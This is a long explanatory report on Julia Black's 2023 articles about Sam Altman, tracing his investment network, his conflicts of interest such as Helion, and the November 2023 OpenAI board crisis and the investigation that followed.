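# Julia Black's 2023 reporting on Sam Altman and his network

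## What did Julia Black publish about Sam Altman in 2023?

Julia Black is a New York journalist who writes long features about the technology industry and its leaders. In 2023 she wrote about Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for two publications. Insider, as Business Insider was then called, ran her profile of him in April. In November, OpenAI's board fired Altman and agreed to take him back five days later. The Information, a subscription site about the technology business, published *From King to Exile to King Again*, an account of that week by Black and her colleague Paris Martineau.

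Altman, born in 1985, left Stanford University after two years and co-founded Loopt, a service that let people share their location by phone. Loopt never drew many users, and the financial company Green Dot bought it in 2012 for $43.4 million. By then Altman had a part-time role at Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains young companies in return for shares. Paul Graham, one of its founders, picked him to run it in 2014, when Altman was 28. Its successes already included Airbnb, Dropbox and Stripe (Fortune, 2023). Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015. In 2019 he left Y Combinator, on terms that reporters later disputed, and took charge of OpenAI full-time. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made him famous.

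OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm to raise money for its research, capping what investors could earn and leaving the nonprofit's directors in control of the whole organisation. These directors answered to no shareholders, unlike the board of an ordinary company, which shareholders elect and can replace. Their duty was to the nonprofit's mission to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) safely and for the benefit of humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board. In November 2023 there were six directors, including Altman, so four votes were enough to remove him.

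### From magazines to the technology beat

Before she became a technology reporter, Black worked in book publishing at HarperCollins, then wrote about pop culture and edited features at Esquire, and also worked at Bon Appétit, according to *Insider hires Black as a correspondent* (Roush, 2021). Insider gave her a staff job in November 2021. She was already freelancing for it and had reported a story about Dave Portnoy, the owner of the sports media company Barstool Sports. Nicholas Carlson, Insider's global editor in chief, welcomed her on Twitter as "persistent, fair, a talented writer".

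Black spent less than two years at Insider, where she wrote long features and investigations and rose to senior correspondent. On 10 July 2023, Roush (2023) reported in *The Information hires Black to write features* that she was moving to The Information to cover technology companies and people. She changed employers about three months after the Altman profile and four months before the board crisis, so her two known pieces about him appeared in different publications.

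In her new job on the Weekend section, she covered "the nexus of tech, media, politics and culture". The Information lists among her earliest pieces an interview with Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the AI company Runway, about "doomerism", the expectation that AI will end in catastrophe. Another early feature covered celebrities licensing AI copies of themselves. She later wrote about a group of Elon Musk's investors and interviewed Meredith Whittaker, the head of the encrypted messaging service Signal. She also wrote a feature on Humane, a start-up with a wearable AI device.

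Altman had invested in Humane, so that feature was connected to him, but only the November article with Martineau has his name in the title. The Information's list shows a feature soon afterwards about *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors. Black seems to cover Altman less as a specialism than as one of the rich and well-connected people in technology whose political and cultural aims she writes about.

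She kept to that subject as her beat moved closer to government, a change Roush (2024) reported that December in *Black to cover tech policy and Trump administration for The Information*. She had left The Information by mid-April 2025, as Roush noted at the time. In December 2025, Vanity Fair hired her to write about technology and business from January 2026 (Roush, 2025).

### What other publications establish about the Insider feature

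This account of the April feature relies only on other publications, which contain very little about it. The research tools blocked Insider's page for the feature, and the account does not use an excerpt that had opened earlier on Business Insider's Dutch site.

No independent page found in the research gives the feature's title, byline or date. This report therefore assumes, without outside confirmation, that Black wrote the feature and that it appeared in April 2023. According to independent pages, Black was on Insider's staff that spring, and her job was to write long profiles. An undated biography, Omidyar Network's *Julia Black*, lists Altman among the influential figures she has covered, along with Musk and the investor Ben Horowitz. This is consistent with an Insider profile but does not confirm one, because the biography does not tie Altman to any one employer or article, and the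 November piece alone would be enough to explain his inclusion.

The Hustle's newsletter *We’ll all be saying Sam Altman’s name a lot*, a short introduction to Altman for business readers, comes closer but doesn't help establish what Black published. It credits two facts to "Insider". The first is that OpenAI had been Altman's full-time focus since 2019. The second is that Retro Biosciences, a life-extension company in which he had invested $180 million, was aiming not for immortality but for "another 10 years of healthy, vigorous life".

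The timing is consistent with Black's feature being the source, since The Hustle gives Altman's age as 38, and he turned 38 on 22 April 2023. But Insider published several articles about him, including a career summary by Britney Nguyen and Jordan Hart that seems to date from January 2023 and that Business Insider was still updating in 2025. A career summary is at least as likely a source for a job's start date, so neither fact can safely be attributed to Black.

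Insider also published an article about Altman dated 3 May 2023. Its author is unconfirmed, and it was not opened for this report because it might have been another version of the April feature. It could equally be a colleague's work or a second piece by Black, so the count of one Insider profile by her could be too low.

None of the publications consulted describes how Black reported the feature, including how many people she spoke to, how many of them she named, and whether Altman gave her an interview. His participation matters because a profile written with its subject's help is useful for different things than one written without it. The research also found no published response to the feature, but it ended before a dedicated search for one.

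### Two other profiles from the same year

The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times both profiled Altman on the same weekend at the turn of March and April 2023. The Profile, a newsletter that recommends profiles, normally put two different people in its subject line. That week, both halves of the subject line, *The King of ChatGPT & the AI Crusader*, referred to Altman, the first time they had described the same person. Black's Insider profile in April would have reached readers who had just had the chance to read two others.

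The Journal's reporters, Berber Jin and Keach Hagey, called their article *The Contradictions of Sam Altman, AI Crusader*. Its headline and summary present a tension in Altman's position, in that he was pushing AI forward as fast as anyone while the technology threatened to lead somewhere terrible. Days earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had written in Time that a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* compares the two articles and calls the Journal's profile detailed and well researched.

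Elizabeth Weil's profile for New York magazine, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, appeared almost six months later, on 25 September. The title compares Altman to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. Altman was by then a more public figure than he had been in spring. He had called for regulation of his own industry in testimony to a Senate subcommittee and had toured the world meeting heads of government. In her subtitle, Weil asked what anyone actually knew about him.

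Altman did talk to Weil, and the interview produced the most widely quoted lines. Pringle (2023) based a news story on them the next day, *Even OpenAI’s Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he’s become*. Altman told the magazine that he was running one of the most important technology projects in the world and added, "I can't imagine that this would have happened to me." He also sympathized with the view that something like OpenAI should be a government project.

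It is unclear how far to believe Altman's astonishment. Pringle also retells the story that Altman worked so hard during his first summer with Y Combinator that he got scurvy, and quotes a 2019 blog post in which Altman wrote that people can reach roughly the top 10 per cent of their field by working either smart or hard, but that reaching the top 1 per cent takes both. Someone who gives that advice has presumably imagined reaching the top himself. Pringle's readers got the part of Weil's article that came from interviewing Altman, which is valuable but is his own account of himself.

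The Journal's profile started from a conflict in what Altman was doing, and New York's started from the puzzle of who he was. The available descriptions of Black's feature show when it appeared but little else, so it is unclear where it stood between these two approaches.

All three appeared before the board crisis, which limits what they could cover. Hagey later expanded her Journal profile into a book, *The Optimist* (2025), which draws on hundreds of interviews with Altman's friends, family, colleagues and investors. It covers his firing and return, as well as much that the 2023 profile mentioned only briefly or left out, as the Washington Free Beacon points out.

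Altman did not welcome the project. He thought a book about him was "a decade or two premature", and he objected that treating one person as the symbol of a whole company or technological revolution distorts history. That objection has some force against any profile of a chief executive, including Black's. It is weaker for OpenAI in 2023 than for most companies, because more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave when the board removed Altman that November. Black wrote about Altman again that month, reporting with Martineau on how he lost his job and got it back.

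## How did Altman build his network, and what has later reporting added?

Much of Altman's network is older than OpenAI and started with Loopt, a company that did badly. Y Combinator took Loopt into its first group of start-ups in 2005, alongside Reddit. Loopt raised more than $30 million from investors including the well-known venture firm Sequoia Capital and New Enterprise Associates, which put in an early $5 million. Green Dot bought Loopt in 2012 for $43.4 million, not much more than the investors had spent. Altman made about $5 million and, in an interview that Fortune quotes, said he walked away "pretty unhappy".

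His reputation survived the company's failure. In a 2008 essay on fundraising, Graham had picked out Altman as a founder who would succeed with or without investors. But some people around Loopt thought less of him, and there were two attempts to remove him as chief executive. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the attempts in a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. They discussed the investigation with Klonick on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). Altman's supporters say the attempts were not serious. Both accounts could be right, since people can sincerely want a chief executive gone without having a real chance of removing him. Altman was still in charge when Green Dot bought the company.

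Altman put a large part of his $5 million into Hydrazine Capital, a venture fund he founded with his brother Jack in April 2012 to pool investors' money and buy shares in young companies. Most of Hydrazine's first fund of $21 million came from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, who was Altman's mentor and main backer. About 75 per cent of the fund, or nearly $16 million, went into Y Combinator companies. By his late twenties, Altman was therefore investing mostly Thiel's money in the start-ups he knew best, and he already worked part-time at Y Combinator, which selected them.

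### What running Y Combinator gave him

Founders apply to Y Combinator when few investors have heard of them. Its partners choose which companies to accept, then advise them for about three months. The program ends with Demo Day, when the companies present to outside investors. By then the partners have watched the founders work and know whose product is growing, while those investors have seen only a short pitch.

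Altman had this knowledge as a partner from 2011 and as president from 2014, and Hydrazine gave him money to invest privately, so he could buy shares while they were cheap. Founders had good reasons to sell to him. His name on the list of investors would reassure other investors, and he could introduce founders to customers, recruits and richer funds. If the company did well, he would profit from his shares and its founders would owe some of their success to him.

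Gulf News reported that Altman was lead partner on 280 Y Combinator deals between 2011 and 2019. These were Y Combinator's investments rather than his own, but each one connected him to a set of founders. Gulf News also reported a count by the research firm PitchBook of 125 companies in which Altman had invested personally since 2010.

Altman gave some companies unusually direct help. When Reddit's chief executive resigned in 2014, Altman ran the company for eight days. During the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when many start-ups could not reach their deposits, he provided money to several of them. At Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, he pushed the engineers towards commercial deadlines. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, credits Altman with making the company "dream big".

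The network also helped him start OpenAI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now its president, came from Stripe, a payments company that had gone through Y Combinator. Altman offered Y Combinator stock when recruiting Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two of the new laboratory's most important researchers. The stock was a share in hundreds of start-ups, which few people starting a nonprofit laboratory could have offered.

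### How he left

The same arrangement caused trouble inside Y Combinator. By 2018 Altman was spending much of his time on OpenAI, and several partners complained to Graham that he was using his position to get first pick of investments. A president who invests privately competes with his colleagues for shares, and he has a reason to give more attention to the companies he partly owns.

In March 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman would move from president to chairman. Reporters later established that the announcement was false and that he never became chairman. For the next four years, the public story was that he had stepped back to concentrate on OpenAI. In November 2023, The Washington Post reported that Graham had removed him. Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn’t the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* summarised that account as a sacking.

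Graham has objected to the word "fired". He told a reporter that "if anyone 'fired' Sam, it was Jessica, not me", meaning Jessica Livingston, his wife and a co-founder of Y Combinator. He added that the word was wrong because Altman "agreed immediately". In May 2024 he repeated the denial publicly. He said Livingston had told Altman that if he was going to run OpenAI full-time, Y Combinator needed someone else, and that he and Livingston would have been equally happy if Altman had chosen Y Combinator.

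Farrow and Marantz gave a less friendly account, in which Graham was "unambiguous" that Altman was removed because the partners did not trust him. Graham also said that Altman had agreed to leave but resisted in practice.

Despite the argument over "fired", in all these versions Y Combinator's leaders raised the matter first and Altman consented. He could also have agreed at once and then been slow to leave. The versions differ mainly on the reason, which Graham has publicly said was a lack of time and the reporting says was a lack of trust. The partners' complaints about investments make it hard to believe that time was the only reason, and the invented chairmanship suggests that somebody wanted the departure to look gentler than it was. Still, Graham was there and gave his milder account under his own name, which counts in its favor.

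### What he owned, and when the public learned of it

Altman's main holdings were already public when Insider ran its feature in 2023, but their value mostly was not. The best figures for individual companies come from a list that Elon Musk's lawyers showed in court in May 2026, during Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity into a business. According to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), the list gave the value of Altman's shares in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, as of 31 December 2025. The last column below uses those figures.

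| Company | Business | Altman's involvement by 2023 | His stake at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | Chairman from 2015; invested $375 million in 2021 | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Payment software | Early investor | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Life extension | Invested $180 million | $258 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Invested in 2014, 2015 and 2021; director until 2022 | Sold |
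| Worldcoin | Cryptocurrency and identity checks | Co-founded the company behind it in 2019 | Not on the list |

Worldcoin's developer, Tools for Humanity, scans people's eyes to prove that each user is a different person, and rewards them with cryptocurrency. By 2023 it had scanned about two million people and raised $250 million. Kenya, one of the first countries where Worldcoin operated, halted its promotion, and regulators in several other countries investigated or suspended it over its use of biometric data.

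At the very end of 2023, Fortune (2023) showed through a freedom of information request that the University of Michigan's endowment had committed $75 million to Hydrazine's fourth fund, in which it was the only outside investor. The endowment had backed Hydrazine once before and had also invested directly in OpenAI. This disclosure was the first confirmation that Altman's firm managed an institution's money as well as money from himself, his brothers and his friends. It also meant that he had been raising a private fund while running OpenAI.

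Estimates of Altman's total wealth followed in 2024. In March, Fortune (2024) used regulatory filings and Bloomberg's calculations to trace the largest part, $1.2 billion, to the Hydrazine funds. In June, a Wall Street Journal investigation found that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion, according to Quartz. The Journal also found that Altman and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies, some of which did business with OpenAI, as Business Insider noted.

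The Information had already counted around 400 investments when Altman was 38, which dates its article to between April 2023 and April 2024, so the Journal's count of companies was less new than it looked. The Journal added the value of the holdings and their overlap with OpenAI's business partners. When Reddit went public in 2024, Altman was its third-largest shareholder, with about 9 per cent, and his shares were worth more than $600 million on the first day of trading.

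In the 2026 disclosures, the nine companies on the court's list accounted for more than $2 billion, and Helion made up about two-thirds of that. A second Journal investigation in June 2026 identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio and found that at least ten had made deals with OpenAI or were discussing them, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026). This Chinese summary is sensational in tone, but its figures for Helion and Retro fit the other sources. Court evidence also showed that Brockman owned shares in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund.

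These later findings came from reporters other than Black, mainly at the Journal, and from lawyers who could compel disclosure.

Forbes estimated Altman's fortune at $4 billion in May 2026, but that estimate was soon out of date. On 4 June, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, almost three times its value in January 2025. The Journal then valued his Helion stake alone at about $4.1 billion on paper, though the company has no revenue.

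### Helion as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone's private stake could affect decisions made for an organisation, even if no bad decision results. Helion is the clearest case among Altman's holdings because his stake is so large and OpenAI needs so much electricity.

Altman recruited Helion into Y Combinator in 2014. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, he invested in Helion and became its chairman. In 2021 he supplied $375 million of its $500 million funding round. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and, by his own testimony, vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI signed a first agreement with Helion in 2024 but has never received any power from the company. Altman described the agreement in court as a way to have the opportunity later.

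He also told the court that he had been "recused from it on both sides". When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked what this had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported from the trial. It did not cover suggesting the company or recommending it to the board, which Altman had done. He also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power. For years he did that work while chairing a company that hoped to sell energy.

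In March 2026, Altman stepped down as chair of Helion Energy's board. Lamba (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership*, reported that he would keep his shares and stay out of any negotiations. Leaving the board ended his duty to act in Helion's interest, which had clashed with his duty to OpenAI, but the shares he kept were the larger problem.

Under the deal being discussed, OpenAI would initially get a guaranteed 12.5 per cent of Helion's output, and the talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. If the 12.5 per cent and the 5 gigawatts refer to the same year, Helion would need to be generating 40 gigawatts by 2030, and it was still building its first power plant. No company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable electricity. A contract this large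 with a famous customer would have made it easier for Helion to raise money well before it delivered any power.

A second proposal had a more direct effect on Altman's wealth. In April 2026 the Journal reported that he had suggested OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times the previous figure. The US House Oversight Committee (2026) repeated the report in a letter to Altman on 8 May. The idea worried some OpenAI employees so much that they stayed out of the Slack channel set up to discuss it, in case their messages ended up in court.

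Altman owned roughly one-third of Helion, worth about $1.65 billion at the old valuation of $5.4 billion. OpenAI would have received less than 1.5 per cent of the company for $500 million. The same deal would have raised the paper value of Altman's shares to more than $10 billion, even if he had sat out every vote.

The investment seems not to have happened, and OpenAI is not among the investors that Helion named in June. Those investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion, less than half of the proposed $35 billion. This rough comparison suggests that OpenAI would have overpaid, though the June valuation also shows that people other than Altman think highly of the company. The valuation is not fully independent, because Thrive Capital, which led the round, is also a major investor in OpenAI.

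Altman has a reasonable defense. OpenAI needs vast amounts of power, and Microsoft had also agreed to buy electricity from Helion. A chief executive who has spent a decade looking for promising energy companies will naturally own shares in some of the ones his company should talk to. The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion* compares his departure from Helion with his exit from Oklo, a nuclear fission company whose chair he gave up in April 2025 to avoid a conflict and leave room for deals with OpenAI. But he left Oklo's board before any deal with OpenAI, whereas he was still chairing Helion when it signed one.

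His other deals vary in how much they could have tempted him. OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from the chip maker Cerebras, but his stake there was worth only $3.2 million at the end of 2025. Reddit is a harder case because Altman helped negotiate a $200 million data deal in 2024, when he was one of its largest shareholders. His "recusal" at Reddit still let him join the talks, though he testified that they grew out of a threatened legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he knew the background, and that the directors kept the final approval for themselves.

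### OpenAI's reply

Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the board crisis, responded to the 2024 investigation by saying that Altman had been transparent about his investments. If so, the new board knew more than the one that fired Altman, which the Journal reported had known little about his personal investments. The old board's complaint about OpenAI's own start-up fund was a separate matter.

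Taylor's answer addresses whether the board knew, but it doesn't help outsiders judge what the directors did with that knowledge. The directors set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, but OpenAI disclosed no details of it. The House Oversight Committee asked for a briefing and for the company's conflict policies going back to 2015. Four days after the House committee's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sold shares to the public. Musk lost his lawsuit, as Grinstein (2026) noted in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, but his defeat did not answer the House committee's questions.

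Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI makes the problem worse. For years it looked like proof that he had no selfish motive, since he was reportedly paid about $65,000 a year and his fortune was in other companies. But if OpenAI overpays a supplier, a chief executive with a large stake in OpenAI loses money along with the other shareholders. Altman would lose almost nothing through OpenAI, and he would gain if he owned part of the supplier.

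In a Vanity Fair interview reported by Dina (2026) in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, Altman said that refusing shares in OpenAI had been a mistake because it made people trust him less. He said he had only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI, through an old Y Combinator investment. A stock market listing would force OpenAI to publish its significant dealings with companies in which its executives have a stake. The company confidentially filed the first papers for a listing in June 2026, but Altman has ruled out listing before the end of the year.

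## What part did Altman's allies play in the November 2023 board crisis?

Martineau and Black published their account within days of Altman's return. The title presents him as a king returning from exile, and the subtitle describes a company gliding towards dominance of AI until "120 hours of self-inflicted chaos". The article opens on Thursday 16 November, the day before the firing, with Altman on stage beside rivals from Google and Meta at the APEC CEO Summit, a meeting of Pacific Rim business leaders in San Francisco. The moderator, Laurene Powell Jobs, asked whether the rapid development of AI could lead to "human catastrophe". Altman brushed the question off, saying "The current models are fine" and that he doubted even the next couple of generations would need heavy regulation.

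Only subscribers to The Information can read past this opening, so the account of the crisis below comes from other reporting. The mention of Powell Jobs gives some idea of how the writers saw the week, since she is the widow of Steve Jobs, whom Apple's board pushed out and who later returned to lead the company to greater success. Fortune (2023) also compared Altman to Jobs the day after the firing, though Jobs was away for 12 years and Altman for five days.

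In that weekend's newsletter, Jon Steinberg of The Information recommended the article as the story of how Altman "survived a palace coup". A coup is an illegitimate seizure of power, but OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who fired Altman, later testified that the board had heard reports of him and Brockman also using the word, phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. "Self-inflicted" is a fairer description, though it doesn't settle whether the damage began with the firing or with the conduct that led to it.

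### The five days

| Date | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | At about noon in San Francisco, the board fires Altman on a video call. It says he was not "consistently candid in his communications". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive, and Brockman resigns hours later. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return. The directors agree in principle to resign, then miss the deadline for doing so. |
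| Sunday 19 November | Altman and Brockman negotiate at OpenAI's offices, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive instead. |
| Monday 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. A letter threatening mass resignations unless the board steps down gathers 745 signatures from about 770 employees. |
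| Tuesday 21 November | Altman and Microsoft's leaders discuss possible directors by text message. Late that night, OpenAI announces a deal for his return. |
| Wednesday 22 November | Altman is chief executive again, under a board of Bret Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. |

### Allies on the board, and allies who had left it

The four directors who voted to remove Altman were McCauley, D'Angelo, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and AI policy researcher Helen Toner. At the start of 2023, they would have been a minority on the nine-member board. Three directors left during the year, including Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early supporter of OpenAI, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements.

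Hagey, Altman's biographer, described a year-long power struggle over who should be on the board. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, an AI-drafted summary of an interview with her, reports that Altman kept proposing his friends. If he had filled even one or two of the empty seats with them, four votes might not have been enough to remove him.

At a dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing, Peter Thiel, Altman's old mentor and backer, warned him of trouble. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which draws on Hagey's reporting, Thiel was worried about the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. Some early press coverage similarly explained the firing as a fight between people who wanted to speed AI up and people who feared it. Most of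 the later evidence is about whether the directors could believe what Altman told them. Safety comes into it mainly because some of the disputed statements were about safety reviews.

### What his friends did

Altman spent much of the crisis at his house in San Francisco, planning his return with lawyers, former staff and friends. The New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz describes this effort, but the details here come from other publications' reports, not from the investigation itself. Chris Lehane, a communications consultant with a background in Democratic politics, encouraged Altman to make his case on social media. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, sent a journalist unflattering information about the board. Airbnb had come through Y Combinator, and The Wall Street Journal reported that Chesky and Powell Jobs were both considered for seats on the new board.

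Others supported Altman in public. Ron Conway, a veteran start-up investor, called the firing a "board coup" and compared it to Apple's removal of Jobs. Graham, from Y Combinator, called the directors "misbehaving children".

The board published one short statement and then said very little, so for days most of what employees and reporters heard came from people who wanted Altman back. His friends also made it plausible that he would start again elsewhere. The investor Vinod Khosla and Alfred Lin of Sequoia Capital both expressed interest in backing a new venture.

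Josh Kushner is harder to classify because he was Altman's friend but would have had a financial reason to help him even without the friendship. His firm, Thrive Capital, was about to lead a large purchase of OpenAI shares, and Bloomberg reported that Thrive was among the investors seeking Altman's reinstatement.

### Microsoft, the staff and the share sale

Microsoft had no say in Altman's firing and learned of it about a minute before the public did. On Monday it said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and it was ready to hire the OpenAI staff who followed them at matching pay. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had made contingency plans to hire them while it sought clarity from the board (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI.

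Whatever Nadella intended, Microsoft's offer made it easier for OpenAI's staff to threaten to resign together. Resigning in protest normally means risking one's income, which deters most employees. The offer meant that OpenAI's researchers could leave as a group and keep working under Altman, which would have left the directors in legal control of an organisation with almost no staff.

The employees also had money at stake. Thrive's planned purchase was a tender offer, in which investors buy shares that employees already own, and it valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Staff at private companies often can't sell their shares for years, so for many employees this was a chance to turn valuable shares into cash. The firing put the sale in doubt, and some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

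The 745 signatures are weak evidence of what employees thought about Altman's honesty, because employees had other reasons to sign. Some signers were surely loyal to him, and many were angry with a board that would not explain itself. Others wanted to protect their shares or their work. Toner later said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Once most of the company had signed, refusing would also have been awkward for anyone who expected to work for him again.

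Sutskever's signature shows that the letter is weak evidence of why its signatories signed. He had gathered evidence against Altman and voted to fire him, but three days later he signed the letter demanding Altman's return. At the trial in 2026, he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

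### Why the board could not hold out

The directors' silence made this easier for Altman's side. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the phrase about candour, and he called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". Staff received an internal memo saying that the decision had not been a response to "malfeasance", which made the firing more puzzling.

Hagey's book offers the best explanation for the directors' silence. Murati had given them some of their most detailed evidence about Altman's management, and they felt they couldn't reveal that she was the source. They were also counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she joined the effort to bring Altman back.

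This explanation is sympathetic but doesn't excuse much. The directors could have protected Murati and still described a few incidents in general terms. They could also have prepared Microsoft, or had a permanent successor ready. By Sunday, possible replacements were reportedly turning them down, including Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub. Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to found its rival Anthropic, declined to discuss a merger of the two companies. Shear finally took the job, and OpenAI's staff responded to his arrival with obscene emojis on Slack.

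### How much does friendship explain?

The order of events suggests that friendship alone was not enough to bring Altman back. His friends were working on his behalf from Friday, but on Sunday night the board still appointed someone else. Microsoft's job offer and the staff letter came on Monday, and the directors agreed to a deal on Tuesday. His departure from Y Combinator in 2019 suggests the same, though less clearly. He already knew many of the same powerful people then, but no staff were threatening to follow him and no large company was offering to hire them.

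On Saturday, before the staff wrote their letter, the directors had already agreed in principle to resign, so the earlier pressure from investors and executives had some effect. Friendship also can't be cleanly separated from money in Altman's network. He and his friends had invested in each other's companies, and Kushner was both a friend and a buyer of OpenAI's shares. Even the staff's loyalty was partly financial, since Altman had led the fundraising that made their shares valuable.

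Still, Altman would probably have returned even if Chesky, Lehane and Conway had stayed silent, though perhaps more slowly and on worse terms. It is much harder to imagine him returning without the staff's support. The friends mainly helped by keeping his return looking likely over the weekend, until people with more leverage had organised.

Altman's allies had more influence over the terms. In a text thread on 21 November, Altman asked Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, about candidates for the new board. GeekWire reported the names when the court released a less redacted version in 2026. Scott's response to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, was a "strong, strong no". Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann,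 a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following year.

Just after the board fired Altman, he was helping to choose a new board in consultation with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Nadella pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions. When asked why he had proposed nobody with a background in AI safety, he said he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

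Altman had insisted that every director who voted against him leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman lost their own board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. Smith thought Summers was too "mercurial" to be a safe choice. Altman privately called the arrangement "bullshit", but said he wanted to save the company and asked whether Microsoft's leaders could accept it.

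### The board's case

Toner gave her fullest public explanation on a podcast in May 2024. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, led with her most striking complaint, that the directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT on Twitter. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI released ChatGPT as a modest research preview, based on technology it already offered developers, and few people there expected it to become famous.

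Toner's complaint about the OpenAI Startup Fund was more serious. The fund invests outside money in young AI companies under OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned it. Toner said he had not told the board this, while presenting himself as a director without a financial interest in the company. OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. He gave up control of it in 2024. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the directors were responsible for checking his conflicts of interest, and they could hardly do so without knowing what he owned.

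Toner also said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from Hagey's book *The Optimist* that gives one example. Altman told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found that only one had been approved. This is a better example than the ChatGPT launch because Altman made a definite statement that the directors could check.

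According to Toner, two executives had also described "psychological abuse" by Altman and supplied screenshots. Later reporting identified Sutskever and Murati as the main sources of the complaints. The New Yorker investigation found that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of annotated messages, documents and photographs at the board's request. In the dossier, they accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to executives and directors. Amodei had also kept notes. Farrow and Marantz described the combined material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

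Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) adds Sutskever's view of what was at stake. An article Hao adapted from the book, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, reports that he told three directors Altman should not have his "finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the remark and Hao's finding that Altman had seemed to be trying to get around safety processes to save time. For Sutskever, at least, honesty and safety were the same problem. A safety review offers little protection if the head of the laboratory can't be relied on to describe it accurately.

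Hagey, Hao and The New Yorker's reporters all rely heavily on what the same few people saw and wrote down, so their accounts are less independent than they seem. Several of those people later founded or ran companies that compete with OpenAI. But the complaints predate the firing, and some rest on messages and documents rather than memory.

### Altman's reply and the WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation that Altman had accepted as a condition of his return. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board the same month.

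Altman's supporters treated the finding that his conduct didn't require removal as an acquittal. But the old board could still have had good reasons to dismiss him, since a board may remove a chief executive it no longer trusts without being obliged to. Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the finding because WilmerHale produced no written report, according to The New Yorker. Altman recalled that incoming directors received oral briefings, but someone involved in the process disputed that.

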